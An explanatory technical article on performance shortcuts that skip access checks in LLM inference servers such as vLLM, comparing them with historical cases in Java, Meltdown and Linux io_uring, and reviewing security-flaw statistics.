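# Performance shortcuts that skip access checks in AI inference and serving systems

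## Access checks and the three ways a fast system skips them

In an access check, a computer system receives a request and decides whether the requester may perform a given action on a given object. A bank's software does this when a clerk opens an account record, and a phone does it when one app tries to read another's files. Services that run large language models also need access checks, because they process prompts from many customers at once on the same chips and must show each answer only to the customer who requested it. Customers who share a service this way are called tenants.

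Access checks take time, so developers of software that has to be fast often skip a check, reuse an earlier result, or delay the check until later. Each of these is a shortcut. Some shortcuts are harmless, but others let one tenant read another's data or let a stranger run the model for free. Telling which are harmless requires knowing what a complete set of checks would look like.

Security engineers use the term "principal" for the user, organisation or program on whose authority a request is made. Access rules can be written as a table with a row for each principal, a column for each object, and entries listing what that principal may do to that object. Few systems store the rules this way. The textbook chapter *Access Control* calculates that a bank with 50,000 staff and 300 applications would need 15 million entries, enough to slow the system down and make administrators' mistakes more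 likely. A common alternative is to attach to each object a list of who may use it. The operating system then has to either check the list at every access, which is slower, or keep a running record of who currently holds which rights, which can become out of date.

### The reference monitor

The classic account of what an access check must do is Anderson's (1972) *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of specialists how to stop a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs. The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do.

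The panel set three requirements for the monitor. It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter it can grant himself any access. The system must always invoke it. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

If designers exempt a group of programs from the rule that access is always checked, Anderson wrote, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. An exemption therefore saves the time a check would take but adds to the code that somebody has to prove correct.

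His worked example was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But to read from a disk or write to a printer, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. To serve as the monitor itself, the supervisor had to be small enough to verify, but with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, and several teams had already broken into it.

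### Complete mediation

Three years later Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, with eight design principles. One, which they called complete mediation, requires a check for authority on every access to every object. They wrote that it applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request.

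Saltzer and Schroeder also warned designers to be sceptical of any proposal to gain performance by remembering the result of an authority check. They did not ban the practice, but said the system must systematically update remembered results if the authority changes. When an owner withdraws a permission (revocation), whoever stores the result therefore has to find and correct every copy. Some decision caches have revocation built in. Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so designers should investigate a violation until they have accounted for it or shown that it does not matter.

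Unix file access shows the drawback of relying on a stored answer. The operating system checks permission when a program opens a file, then gives the program a file descriptor it can use without another check. According to *Access Control*, the descriptor keeps granting access for some time after the file's permissions, or even its owner, have changed, because instant revocation across a whole system is "just too expensive". Smith (2012), looking back at the 1975 principles, agreed that ignoring such changes might be efficient but thought the risk serious for long-running distributed programs, a category that includes inference services.

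Yet Smith also called complete mediation "sensible but obsolete". He argued that modern networks spread their decisions over firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products, and that no single device has enough information to decide alone. That description roughly fits an inference service, but his example is a virus hidden in an email, and recognising a virus requires judging content. Whether one tenant may read another's stored prompt depends only on the reader's label and the owner's, so any component that has both can decide. The difficulty in a distributed system is getting the labels to the component that needs them and confirming that no route bypasses it.

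### One chat request, step by step

Suppose an employee of a law firm pastes a contract into a chat application and asks for a summary. The firm is one of the provider's many tenants. The provider runs vLLM, an open-source inference engine that schedules requests and runs the model on accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs).

The request first reaches a gateway, the server that routes traffic to the models. Here the provider can check whether the request's key belongs to an active account, whether that account may use this model, and whether it has stayed within its limits. Those checks protect computing time and any model that only some customers may use. The gateway also identifies the tenant. If it doesn't pass that identity on, later parts of the system can't distinguish the law firm's requests from those of its competitors.

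The API server comes next. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes it as the process that receives web requests, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and later streams the result back. The server can check which functions a caller may use. vLLM's *Security* guide lists functions the same server can expose that pause generation or replace the model's weights, and a customer who may request a summary should not be able to use either. The server can also check whether a stored response belongs to the caller who requests it by number.

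The API server passes the request to the engine core, where a scheduler chooses which requests go into the next step of work. To protect other tenants' service, a check here would verify that a tenant may take so large a share of the step, or that the caller cancelling a request is the one who sent it. This stage also adds many internal entry points. One vLLM configuration for eight GPUs runs 17 processes (four API servers, four engine cores, eight workers and a coordinator), and any API server can send work to any engine core. AMD's *ATOM architecture guide* describes a similar division into processes for AMD's own engine, which is modelled on vLLM.

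Each GPU has a worker process that loads the weights and runs the model. A worker could check that its instructions come from the engine core that owns it. This check would protect the weights and every prompt in the current batch.

The worker processes the contract in two phases. In prefill, it handles all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In decoding, it generates the rest one at a time, with each new token depending on all the tokens before it. The engine stores two sets of numbers per token and layer, called keys and values, in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to repeat earlier work at every step. Prefill fills the cache, and decoding reads it and appends to it.

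Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between a request's arrival and the first token of the answer. It includes the wait for the scheduler, and *InferScale* (2026) notes that prefill makes up a major part of it. A check before prefill therefore delays the user once, but a check inside the decoding loop would add overhead at every token, which gives engineers a stronger reason to leave it out.

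The KV cache is large. *Stream2LLM* (2026) gives its size in bytes for a sequence of $\ell$ tokens as

$$M_{KV} = 2L\,\ell\,d\,\frac{h_{kv}}{h}\,b$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width of the model's internal representation, $h$ the number of attention heads, $h_{kv}$ the number of heads that have keys and values of their own, and $b$ the bytes per number. With 32 layers, a width of 4,096, 32 heads of which 8 keep keys and values, and 2 bytes per number, that comes to 131,072 bytes per token, so a contract of 8,192 tokens fills a gibibyte. Every concurrent request needs a cache of its own, and all of them compete for the same GPU memory. Engines respond by cutting the cache into small blocks and by reusing blocks when a later prompt begins with the same tokens. Such a reusable store is a prefix cache; in vLLM, as *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) describes it, the engine finds matches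 by hashing blocks of 16 tokens by default.

The cache should check that a block belongs to the request reading it, or to a tenant who has agreed to share it. This check protects the contract itself, because the model computed the block's keys and values from the contract's text. *BlockJack* (2026) points out that the mapping from requests to blocks determines which stored state a request reads, and that a corrupted mapping can still look valid. Authenticating the request at the gateway doesn't prevent this. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes tests that sent vLLM and a second engine, SGLang, streams of concurrent requests. The tests found breaks in the isolation between requests' caches, even though every request was valid and used only documented features.

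Hardware memory checks don't catch such errors, because they distinguish only processes, and one worker process serves all the tenants whose requests are in the batch. Processors do control which memory addresses a process may use, and *Access Control* ranks these low-level controls as simpler and more reliable than those in applications. The driver and hardware can also check whether a process may touch a region of the accelerator's memory, and so keep an unrelated program on the same machine away from weights and caches. But the separation between the law firm and its competitor depends on the engine's own bookkeeping.

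Large models run across several machines, and some providers run prefill on one machine and decoding on another, so intermediate results and whole KV caches cross the network. Before accepting a command or sending a cache, each machine could check that the machine it is connected to belongs to the cluster and has permission to make that request. These checks would protect prompts in transit and prevent outsiders from sending commands to the machines.

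Finally, the API server streams the answer back token by token. It can check that the connection belongs to the employee who asked, so that the summary doesn't go to the wrong tenant. During a long answer, it can also check that her key is still valid, so that the service stops working on the request if her access has ended.

### Fast paths, cached permissions and bypass routes

A privileged fast path is a quicker code path that skips the full access check for callers presumed trusted. For example, vLLM sends some of the traffic between machines through PyTorch Distributed, the communication component of a widely used machine-learning library, and vLLM's developers warn that this component accepts connections from anywhere without checks. The design relies on only trusted callers being able to reach the link, and operators have to ensure this themselves by isolating the network.

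A cached permission is the stored result of an earlier access check, which the system reuses instead of repeating the check. Suppose the gateway looks up the law firm's key in the account database, finds it valid, and keeps that result for five minutes, which is its time to live (TTL). If the firm withdraws the key one minute later, the key still works for another four minutes. The gateway did run the check, and the result was correct at the time.

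A bypass route reaches an object without passing the access check on the usual route. In vLLM, for example, an operator can set an API key, which the server then requires for the usual chat function. The same server also offers a route called /invocations, made for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker, which leads to the same inference functions but requires no key. The vLLM developers call this route "particularly concerning" and recommend placing another server in front that admits only the routes the operator has listed and adds its own authentication.

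Sorting shortcuts this way is useful because each kind needs a different repair. A fast path needs either the missing check or a barrier that keeps outsiders from using it. For a cached permission, designers must decide how long the result stays valid and how revoking access will invalidate it. A bypass route must first be found, then either closed or given the same check as the main entrance. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that ordinary use does not reveal unwanted access paths, because ordinary users do not try them.

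### When the data stay protected but their presence shows

A system can leak information even when no access check is missing. If the law firm's contract is in a prefix cache and another tenant sends a prompt with the same opening, prefill has less to do and the first token arrives sooner. The other tenant can infer from the shorter delay that somebody has recently sent that text. This is a timing side channel, a leak through how long an operation takes. A stricter check on the caller's key would not prevent it, because the other tenant was entitled to send the prompt, got the right answer to it, and never read the contract. Defences against timing attacks on prefix caches therefore separate the cached entries.

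vLLM lets a caller attach an identifier to an image. The engine then uses that identifier to find the image in its caches instead of computing a hash of the contents, so two callers who present the same identifier share one entry. vLLM's developers explain that a caller who deliberately reuses someone else's identifier receives output derived from that person's image. The content leaks because nothing checks whether the second caller may use the entry.

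Complete mediation strictly requires an access check whenever a system reuses another tenant's object, whether it is a prompt block or an image. Skipping the check gives the second caller less in the case of a prompt block, because he must already have the text to match it and learns only that someone else had it too. He can match an image using only its label, without having the image itself.

### Was speed the reason?

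Evidence that a system skips an access check for speed is often thin, so each case needs one of three labels. Speed is the documented reason if the developers cite performance in their own documents or code. It is the inferred reason if they give no reason but the design, or an outside expert, points to performance. The third label covers cases where the reason is something else, such as compatibility or oversight, or where nobody has stated one.

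PyTorch Distributed meets the strictest standard. vLLM's developers repeat this point from PyTorch's security guide: "No authorization protocol is included for performance reasons." The image identifiers also qualify because, according to the vLLM guide, they avoid rehashing large files on repeated requests.

We infer that the mainframes of 1972 left the operating system's own memory accesses unchecked partly for speed. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, wrote that software controls on what the operating system itself could reference would bring "considerable penalties in operating efficiency". This is an early and clear statement of the trade-off, but it comes from a panel of outside critics, who also gave other reasons for the lack of controls. The supervisor needed to reach all of memory to do its work, and most machines offered no convenient way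 to restrict it.

The /invocations route exists for compatibility, and nothing in the guide suggests that it skips the key check for speed. vLLM's optional gRPC port, another way to send requests to the engine, also lacks authentication. The developers describe it as an internal interface and don't explain the omission, so it does not count as a check skipped for speed.

A flaw that vLLM (2026) disclosed in June looks like a simple oversight. The key check and the router, which picks the function to run, took the request's path from different places. If the two paths differed, a request could reach a protected function while the key check was applied to the other path. Instances behind a web server that follows the HTTP standard were not affected. Making both components read the same path adds no measurable time, so a repair of this kind doesn't need to be justified on performance grounds.

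## How speed exceptions failed in Java, processors and operating systems

Engineers made an exception to a thorough check in each of three systems, Java, mainstream processors and Linux, to gain speed. All three exceptions predate today's inference engines, so their assumptions have had time to fail and developers have had time to try repairs.

### Java: looking only at the last caller

Java's designers wanted its runtime, the program that executes Java code, to run untrusted code safely. The main example was the applet, a small program that a web page sends to a visitor's browser. An applet runs alongside the Java Class Library, a large body of trusted code that can open files and network connections. When the applet calls a library method and that method calls another, the runtime keeps the unfinished calls in order on a list called the call stack.

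Before a sensitive action, such as opening a file, the runtime is supposed to inspect every entry on the stack. Number the entries from 1 (the first caller) to $n$ (the latest), and let $P_i$ be the permissions of the code in entry $i$. An action that needs permission $p$ may go ahead only if

$$p \in P_1 \cap P_2 \cap \dots \cap P_n$$

The check therefore fails if an applet without the permission is anywhere on the stack, even if the applet asked trusted code to open the file. When trusted code has a good reason to help, such as reading one harmless settings file, its author can have it call doPrivileged. The runtime then ignores all callers before that point, and the author is responsible for what happens inside the call.

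Inspecting the stack is slow because the runtime must first reconstruct the stack in a form it can examine. *Hardening Java's Access Control by Abolishing Implicit Privilege Elevation* (Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues, 2017) identifies 35 library methods that skipped the inspection under certain conditions. Most of these methods checked the immediate caller instead and allowed the call if that caller came from an acceptable place, such as the class library itself.

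This privileged fast path was safe only if library code never used its privilege on behalf of untrusted code. Everyone who later added code to the library had to follow that rule, yet the methods' documentation rarely mentioned the exception. Holzinger and colleagues give a simplified example. A library class calls a file-opening method to read one fixed settings file, which is harmless. In a later release, another developer adds a convenience method that accepts a file name from its caller and passes it on. When an applet calls the convenience method, the file-opening method's immediate caller is library code, so it skips the inspection and opens whatever file the applet named. Security engineers call the convenience method a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of a caller that lacks it.

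Some exceptions depended on even finer details. One method in Java 7 update 25 decided whether to skip the check by looking at the fourth entry on the stack. Splitting a function in two, normally a harmless change, could shift the entries so that the method examined the wrong one. A comment elsewhere in the library warned developers not to refactor.

*Understanding Caller-Sensitive Method Vulnerabilities* (Cifuentes, Gross and Keynes, 2015) describes a spike of Java attacks in late 2012 and early 2013. The flaws included unguarded caller-sensitive methods, whose behaviour depends on the caller. Holzinger and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 36% of the exploits found in the wild combined such a method with a confused deputy. That figure doesn't isolate skipped inspections, since many caller-sensitive methods skip none. Of the 86 candidates Holzinger's team reviewed, 35 skipped an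 inspection. Of 48 exploits by the research firm Security Explorations, at least four depended on a skipped inspection. The vendor's first fix was flawed, and the firm got three of those four working again with slight changes.

Holzinger and colleagues proposed making every exception explicit. They removed the conditions from 32 of the 35 methods, so that these always ran the permission check, and deleted one unused method. The other two kept their exceptions because the permission check itself calls them, and checking those calls would have caused an endless loop. To keep existing programs working, the team then wrapped 1,399 calls inside the library in doPrivileged. A convenience method added after the change would have no such wrapper, so an applet that called it would fail the permission check.

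To measure the effect on speed, the team ran twelve programs from DaCapo, a suite of real Java applications, on the original and the modified library. Each program ran 250 timed rounds after 750 warm-up rounds. The modified version was at most 1% slower, and in one case 3% faster. The team mostly attributed these differences to the runtime's ordinary instability. One pass through the suite made more than 900,000 calls to the changed methods. But when the team called the methods in isolation with the security checks switched on, the median time per call rose from 0.45 to 2.05 microseconds, and the worst case added 20.5 microseconds.

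Holzinger and colleagues found that an explicit exception runs about as fast as a hidden one. They explain the missing slowdown by the fact that the doPrivileged wrappers also cut the inspection short, so the results don't show that a full inspection is fast. Reviewers can at least search the code for explicit exceptions. But the tool wrapped calls from existing confused deputies along with the legitimate ones, so someone trained in security would still have to review the wrappers one by one. Some older applications would also need new permissions, and a few of Java's standard permissions are so coarse that they would grant more than the old exception did.

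Holzinger and colleagues had to review code, run tests and ask Oracle's representatives before they could confirm that performance was one reason for the Java exceptions and convenience another. This evidence of motive comes very close to the documented standard, but the motive is labelled "inferred" here because the confirmation came from a conversation reported by outside researchers.

### Meltdown: a permission check that came too late

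Processors check memory accesses in hardware. The operating system gives each running program, or process, a page table that maps its addresses to physical memory. Permission flags in the table reserve some pages for the kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages every user's data.

An operating system can keep a program out of kernel memory in two ways. It can leave the kernel out of the program's page table, so the program has no address for it, but then it must switch tables on every call to the kernel and again on return. Or it can include the kernel in every table and rely on the flags to block access, which is what operating systems mostly did. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains that this kept the kernel's pages in memory and their translations in the processor's cache of recent address lookups when the system switched contexts.

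Processor designers also saved time, through out-of-order execution. Fetching data from memory is slow, so a processor executes later instructions while it waits, and discards their results if it turns out they should not have run. According to *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018), a processor could read a forbidden address before the permission check finished and discard the result afterwards, which amounts to postponing the access check.

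Postponing the permission check is safe only if discarding an instruction undoes all its effects. *Meltdown* (2018) showed that discarded instructions leave traces in the processor's cache, and that a program can work out the forbidden data from these traces by timing its own memory accesses. An ordinary process could read all the kernel memory in its page table. On Linux and OS X that included the machine's entire physical memory, and on Windows a large part of it, so the process could also read other programs' data.

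This leak required both shortcuts. The attack would have had nothing to read if the kernel had been left out of the page table, and the flags would have been sufficient if the processor had finished the check before using the data. Operating system developers relied on a guarantee that a program would never receive the result of a forbidden read, but they had no guarantee about the read's side effects.

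The fix, kernel page-table isolation, removes the kernel from each process's address space, except for the parts the processor needs to enter the kernel. Its designers originally built it to stop a different attack, which revealed the kernel's location in memory. All major operating systems deployed versions of it, although *Fallout* (2019) describes the performance losses as potentially significant.

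How much a program slows down depends mainly on how often it calls the kernel, because isolation adds a page-table switch on every entry and return, and some overhead when the kernel copies the program's data. If a program makes $r$ calls a second and each takes $c$ seconds longer with isolation, it loses about a fraction $rc$ of its time. If $c$ were half a microsecond, a program that computes in its own memory and makes 1,000 calls a second would lose 0.05%. A server that makes 200,000 calls a second, mostly to move small pieces of data, would lose 10%, so a slowdown measured on one workload is a poor guide to the slowdown on another.

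Page-table isolation also relied on the assumption that a program can't reach memory missing from its page table. *Fallout* describes how an attack called Foreshadow reached such memory. Isolation stopped the attack it was deployed against, but the processor still didn't check permissions in time.

Speed again appears to be the reason that operating systems mapped the kernel into every process's address space. *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* and *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* both give performance as the reason, and *Meltdown* points to the efficient transitions from user processes to the kernel that the mapping allowed. Their agreement makes the motive hard to doubt, but it is still an inference, because none of the three was written by the developers of the operating systems or the processors.

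### Linux io_uring: requests outside the system-call filter

A Linux program normally makes a system call, a controlled entry into the kernel, for each file or network operation. Since these requests arrive at one place, operators put filters and monitors there. A common filter is seccomp, a kernel feature that allows or blocks system calls by their number and arguments. Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, uses seccomp to disable around 44 of more than 300 system calls by default, according to its *Seccomp security profiles for Docker*.

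System calls take time, and a busy server makes many of them. With io_uring, the program and the kernel share queues in memory. The program adds requests to one queue, and the kernel works through them. In one mode, a kernel thread keeps polling the queue, so the program can submit work without making a system call. A system-call filter can block the creation of the queues, but once they exist, the filter cannot check the individual requests inside them.

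The kernel's own access checks mostly stayed in place. Samba developer Stefan Metzmacher pointed out on the kernel mailing list that io_uring's socket operations, such as sending and connecting, already passed through the same security hooks as the corresponding system calls, and that opening a file also used shared code. He argued that any operation that skipped a kernel check should be fixed. A program therefore could not use io_uring to open files it had no permission to open, but it could make requests that the operator's extra filter would have blocked or the operator's monitor would have recorded.

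According to a July 2020 reader comment on *Operations restrictions for io_uring* (2020), an article on the Linux news site LWN, the container tools Docker and LXD at first allowed io_uring because it offered only operations that their default filters already permitted, so allowing it didn't change the policy. The commenter added that there had been little discussion of future problems and that the decision might need another look as io_uring gained features. The argument was fair for the default filters in 2020, but it didn't apply to operators with stricter filters or to monitoring, which is meant to record permitted operations as well as forbidden ones.

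Kernel developers started with auditing. In May 2021, Moore's *Add LSM access controls and auditing to io_uring* proposed recording io_uring operations and adding control points for Linux security modules, which enforce an administrator's rules inside the kernel. The merge stalled that November because, according to the reply to *SELinux patches for v5.16* (2021), nothing in the proposal showed that anyone had discussed it with io_uring's developers. Linux 5.16 still included the changes. Phoronix's *SELinux/LSM/Smack Controls + Auditing For IO_uring Comes With Linux 5.16* quotes the developers as saying that io_uring had lacked proper audit records and control over unusual features, such as running a request under different credentials.

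The repair, Moore's *audit, io_uring, io-wq* (2021), also included an exception. It let developers mark individual operations to skip auditing, with a warning that they must take great care not to exempt anything relevant to security. This exception has a name in the code and a contact address for questions.

Many operators restricted or disabled io_uring, though the reason they gave was usually its bugs. Google (2023) reported that 60% of the past year's submissions to its reward programme for Linux kernel exploits had used io_uring, and concluded that only trusted components should have it. According to Phoronix's *Google Limiting IO_uring Use Due To Security Vulnerabilities*, Google disabled io_uring in ChromeOS and on its production servers, blocked Android apps from using it, and was working on disabling it by default in one of its cloud container services. Docker's default filter now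 blocks all three io_uring system calls because attackers could exploit flaws in io_uring to break out of containers. Makers of monitoring tools instead added detection for io_uring itself, as Sysdig's *Detecting and Mitigating io_uring Abuse for Malware Evasion* describes.

Blocking the interface closes the gap in filtering, but the operator loses all the speed it provides. In January 2026, io_uring's maintainer, Jens Axboe, wrote in *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions* (2026) that the mismatch with seccomp was a gap that needed closing. An older io_uring filter could only switch each type of operation on or off, and a program had to apply it to each set of queues before enabling them. A month later, Axboe described his new filters in *io_uring cBPF filter support* (2026). They can also examine a request's contents, such as the kind of network socket it would open. Child processes inherit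 these filters, and any filters added later can only tighten the rules.

The new filters run after the kernel has copied the request's data into its own memory, so the program can't change the data between the check and the operation. The kernel also doesn't have to copy the data twice. Axboe's pull request includes no timings, so the effect on speed is still unknown. Linus Torvalds merged the filters on 10 February 2026, according to *History log of /linux/io_uring/bpf_filter.c* (2026).

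io_uring's developers documented speed as a reason for its shared queues, but the gap in filtering was a side effect. The Linux Programmer's Manual's *io_uring(7)* says that the queues allow efficient input and output and avoid copying where possible, and the copy of the manual that Android distributes adds that polling avoids the overhead of system calls. Axboe attributes the filtering gap to seccomp's design, which assumes traditional system calls, and not to a decision to save the time that filtering takes. Some of io_uring's savings are unrelated to access checks. Slides published by Kernel Recipes (2025), a Linux kernel conference, put the overhead of ordinary bookkeeping for open files at 3 to 5% in some programs, and io_uring can avoid that too.

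### The common pattern

In all three cases, the check covered one path to the object but left another unchecked. Java's inspection protected a file only if the immediate caller appeared to be outside code. The processor's permission check controlled what an instruction could officially return, but the same information leaked through the cache. Seccomp filtered requests made as system calls, but io_uring accepted the same requests through a queue. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to an object, including access through any path added later.

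Each faster path also relied on an assumption about its users that nobody enforced. Java's fast path was meant for library code that managed its privileges carefully. Mapping the kernel into every process was safe only if programs could learn nothing beyond what the processor formally returned to them. Container tools allowed io_uring for programs whose operators accepted the default filter. Each assumption was plausible at the time, and testing with ordinary programs would have confirmed it.

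The assumptions broke in different ways, which affects how an engineer might catch the next failure. Java's failed when a later developer added a harmless-looking method, so a reviewer who knew about the exception could have stopped it. Engineers should have questioned the io_uring assumption when the kernel gained a second way to make old requests. Meltdown required no software change. Researchers discovered a hardware effect that had existed for years, and no review of new code would have found it. A second barrier would have helped, and page-table isolation provided one, but it added overhead that many programs had previously avoided.

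These systems had two paths for the sake of speed, but paths added for other reasons can also skip checks. vLLM's /invocations route, which exists for compatibility, lets requests reach the model without the usual key. An engineer who searches a serving system only for performance code will miss routes like this.

These three cases don't show how often speed exceptions fail. They are well known because they failed, and exceptions that worked would have left little to study. The cases do support the practice Holzinger and colleagues recommend of documenting each trade-off between security and performance and measuring it again at regular intervals. For an inference engine, a useful note beside the shortcut would name the check it skips, the callers it was written for and the time it saved on the hardware used at the time.

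## Which security flaws cause most failures

If speed exceptions caused most security failures, an engineer with a week to examine a serving system could start with the code written for performance. Researchers and public bodies have collected security flaws since the 1970s, and their collections help in deciding where to look first. Nearly all of them record what was wrong with a piece of software, but hardly any record why its developers built it that way.

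### Flaws in early operating systems

Some of the earliest evidence comes from penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system with its owner's consent. In *Operating System Penetration* (1975), Linde set out the Flaw Hypothesis Methodology, which most serious testers adopted. Testers study how the system works, list possible flaws, confirm or reject each one using documents and tests, and generalise from the confirmed flaws to guess at others. Linde also listed generic attacks and functions prone to flaws, but Landwehr, Bull and colleagues noted in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (1994) that he didn't sort the flaws systematically. His lists can help testers guess where flaws might be, but they don't rank those guesses by likelihood.

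A year later, Abbott, Chin and colleagues (1976), in *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems*, examined three systems for a project called RISOS. IBM's OS/MVT and Univac's 1100 Series system were the most common large systems in the US federal government. The third, TENEX, already had a detailed security analysis to draw on. The team sorted flaws into seven categories:

- incomplete checks on the values a program receives
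- inconsistent checks on those values
- unintended sharing of confidential data
- checks that another process can invalidate before the system acts on them
- inadequate identification or authorisation of users
- limits that users can exceed
- other logic errors

The report describes 17 actual flaws, too few to rank seven categories. The team also withheld many details of flaws that had no reasonable fix, so the published examples probably lean towards fixable ones. In the foreword, Dennis Branstad and Theodore Linden complained that the same flaws kept reappearing in different systems.

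The Protection Analysis project at the University of Southern California tried to use that repetition. In *Pattern-Directed Protection Evaluation*, Carlstedt, Bisbey and Popek (1975) proposed describing known errors as general patterns and searching other systems for them, but the search proved hard to automate. Bisbey and Hollingworth's *Protection Analysis*, the project's 1978 final report, drew on more than 100 errors from six operating systems. The researchers began with ten categories and ended with four: porous boundaries between users, missing validation, confusion over names, and badly ordered operations. The first category includes memory that still holds one user's data when the system gives it to another. An inference engine could make the same error with blocks of its KV cache. The team never published its database, which has since disappeared, so nobody can now determine which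 category was largest.

Landwehr and colleagues published a collection of 50 security flaws from the open literature, choosing cases that were clear enough to classify and could do more than superficial damage. They recorded how, when and where each flaw entered its system, so others can count the flaws of each kind.

Thirty-two of the 50 flaws were accidental. Ten were malicious programs such as viruses, and the other eight came from deliberate decisions made without malice. The largest accidental class was validation, with ten cases in which programs failed to check their inputs properly. Seven cases involved porous boundaries, and five involved inadequate identification or authentication.

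There were more missing access checks than the five flaws in the identification class suggest. In IBM's MVS, for instance, a user without access to a file could still reserve it for exclusive use, which kept others out. Landwehr and colleagues attributed this flaw to an omitted permission check but put it in the validation class. Two of the five identification flaws were in Unix programs that ran with the system's access controls switched off. One program deleted files after printing them and the other displayed lines from configuration files, and neither adequately checked whether the user had permission for the file.

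In the sample studied by Landwehr and colleagues, 22 flaws entered during requirements or design and 15 during coding. This tentatively suggests reading a system's design before its code. Landwehr and colleagues warned that the sample was neither random nor recent and mostly covered operating systems.

### How often speed was the reason

The appendix to the 1994 collection sometimes comments on why a flaw existed, and it cites efficiency as a factor in two of the 50 cases.

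One such flaw was in Multics, an early time-sharing system that arranged programs in rings, with the most privileged code in ring 0. Its designers planned to let only ring 0 code run in master mode, in which the machine accepts every instruction. But on the GE-645 computer, they let the module that reported faults run in master mode in the user's ring "for reasons of efficiency". The module trusted a register that the user's program could change, so a user could gain control of the system. Keeping the module in ring 0 would have removed this privileged fast path.

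The other was the password check in TENEX. The system compared a password with the stored one character by character and stopped at the first mismatch. It also read the user's attempt directly from the user's own memory, and the system's count of memory fetches could reveal how far the comparison had gone. A user could therefore work out the password one character at a time. For a password of $N$ characters from an alphabet of $m$, this reduced the search from

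$$m^N \quad\text{to}\quad Nm$$

possibilities. With eight characters and 36 symbols, that is a drop from about 2.8 trillion to 288. The check gave the right answer every time, but the way it ran leaked information. Copying the attempt into protected memory before comparing it would have removed this signal.

Two more cases are arguable. IBM's VM/370 ran parts of its input and output programs from memory that users could alter, which Landwehr and colleagues thought might have been a conscious compromise for efficiency and compatibility. In an experimental secure system for DEC's VAX computers, processors shared a data bus, and one program could signal to another by causing delays on the bus. Landwehr and colleagues cite this as an example of hardware that creates a hidden channel by sharing resources efficiently.

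Even with both included, speed contributed to four of the 50 flaws, or 8%. The appendix gives other explanations for other flaws. Multics at first accepted batches of punched cards without identifying the sender, perhaps because the programmer found the planned protection too complicated. Unix's mail program shipped with a debugging option that let strangers run commands.

Many of the motives given in the collection are guesses, so the true share of flaws caused by speed exceptions may be higher. Even so, the collection doesn't support the idea that speed exceptions cause most failures. Counting flaws by class can't test that idea, because the class names don't show whether speed was the motive. For example, the Multics flaw is filed under validation and the TENEX flaw under covert channels.

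### Searching kernels for missing checks

Collections of reported flaws include only what people happened to find. Two studies of the Linux kernel instead searched the code itself for missing checks. Kernel developers must place a security hook before every sensitive operation so that a security module can approve or refuse it. *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) tested the placement of these hooks. Its tool labelled each object as unchecked until it had passed a hook, then reported any sensitive operation that could receive an unchecked object.

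The tool found several potential vulnerabilities, and the team showed that one was exploitable. The kernel checked an open file, then looked it up again by its number before locking it, so a program could substitute a different file in between. IBM's OS/360 had much the same flaw. It read a file's name, checked the password, and read the name again before opening the file. The mismatch between vLLM's key check and its router is similar. The repair in each case is to use the same copy that was checked.

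In 2019, Zhang, Shen and colleagues presented PeX, a tool that works out which kernel functions need a permission check and examines the paths that lead to them. It reported 36 new errors in Linux 4.18.5, and kernel developers had confirmed 14 of them. The errors included inconsistent and redundant checks as well as missing ones. Both studies show that such errors remain in mature code that many people have reviewed. Neither tool looked for other kinds of flaw, so the results don't show how common missing checks are compared with those flaws.

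### Why current rankings disagree

The main public data on security flaws in modern software come from vulnerability records. Each published vulnerability gets an entry in a catalogue called CVE. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains a second catalogue, CWE, of the underlying types of weakness, and ranks these types every year by how common and how severe they are. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports 39,080 vulnerability records in the latest dataset, and its *2025 “On the Cusp” Weaknesses Insights* (2025) reports 571 types of weakness in the same dataset.

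Cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another person's browser, ranks first in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*. Missing authorization, where software never checks whether the requester may do something, ranks fourth. Incorrect authorization, where the check exists but gives wrong results, ranks 17th. The table compares the five access-control entries with two others that attackers often use. Its last column counts vulnerabilities that also appear in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue.

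| Weakness | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2024 | Known exploited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Missing authorization | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Incorrect authorization | 17 | 18 | 4 |
| Improper access control | 19 | not ranked | 1 |
| Missing authentication for a critical function | 21 | 25 | 11 |
| Authorization bypass through a user-controlled key | 24 | 30 | 0 |
| Use of memory after its release | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| Operating-system command injection | 9 | 7 | 20 |

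The rise of missing authorization from ninth to fourth may reflect a change in MITRE's method in 2025 rather than more careless developers. MITRE used to convert every label to a simplified list of 130 weaknesses, but now it uses the labels that the records' publishers chose. Improper privilege management, for example, had 219 records under the new method and would have had 633 if MITRE had still included its subtypes. It fell out of the top 25, though MITRE thinks the old method would probably have kept it in.

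CISA's announcement *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) describes the list as the most critical weaknesses that adversaries exploit. Ranking them by exploitation count would give a different order. Missing authorization has no entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, while missing authentication, 17 places lower on the list, has 11. The top 25 have 123 entries in total, though some vulnerabilities may be counted twice. The five access-control weaknesses account for 16 of those entries.

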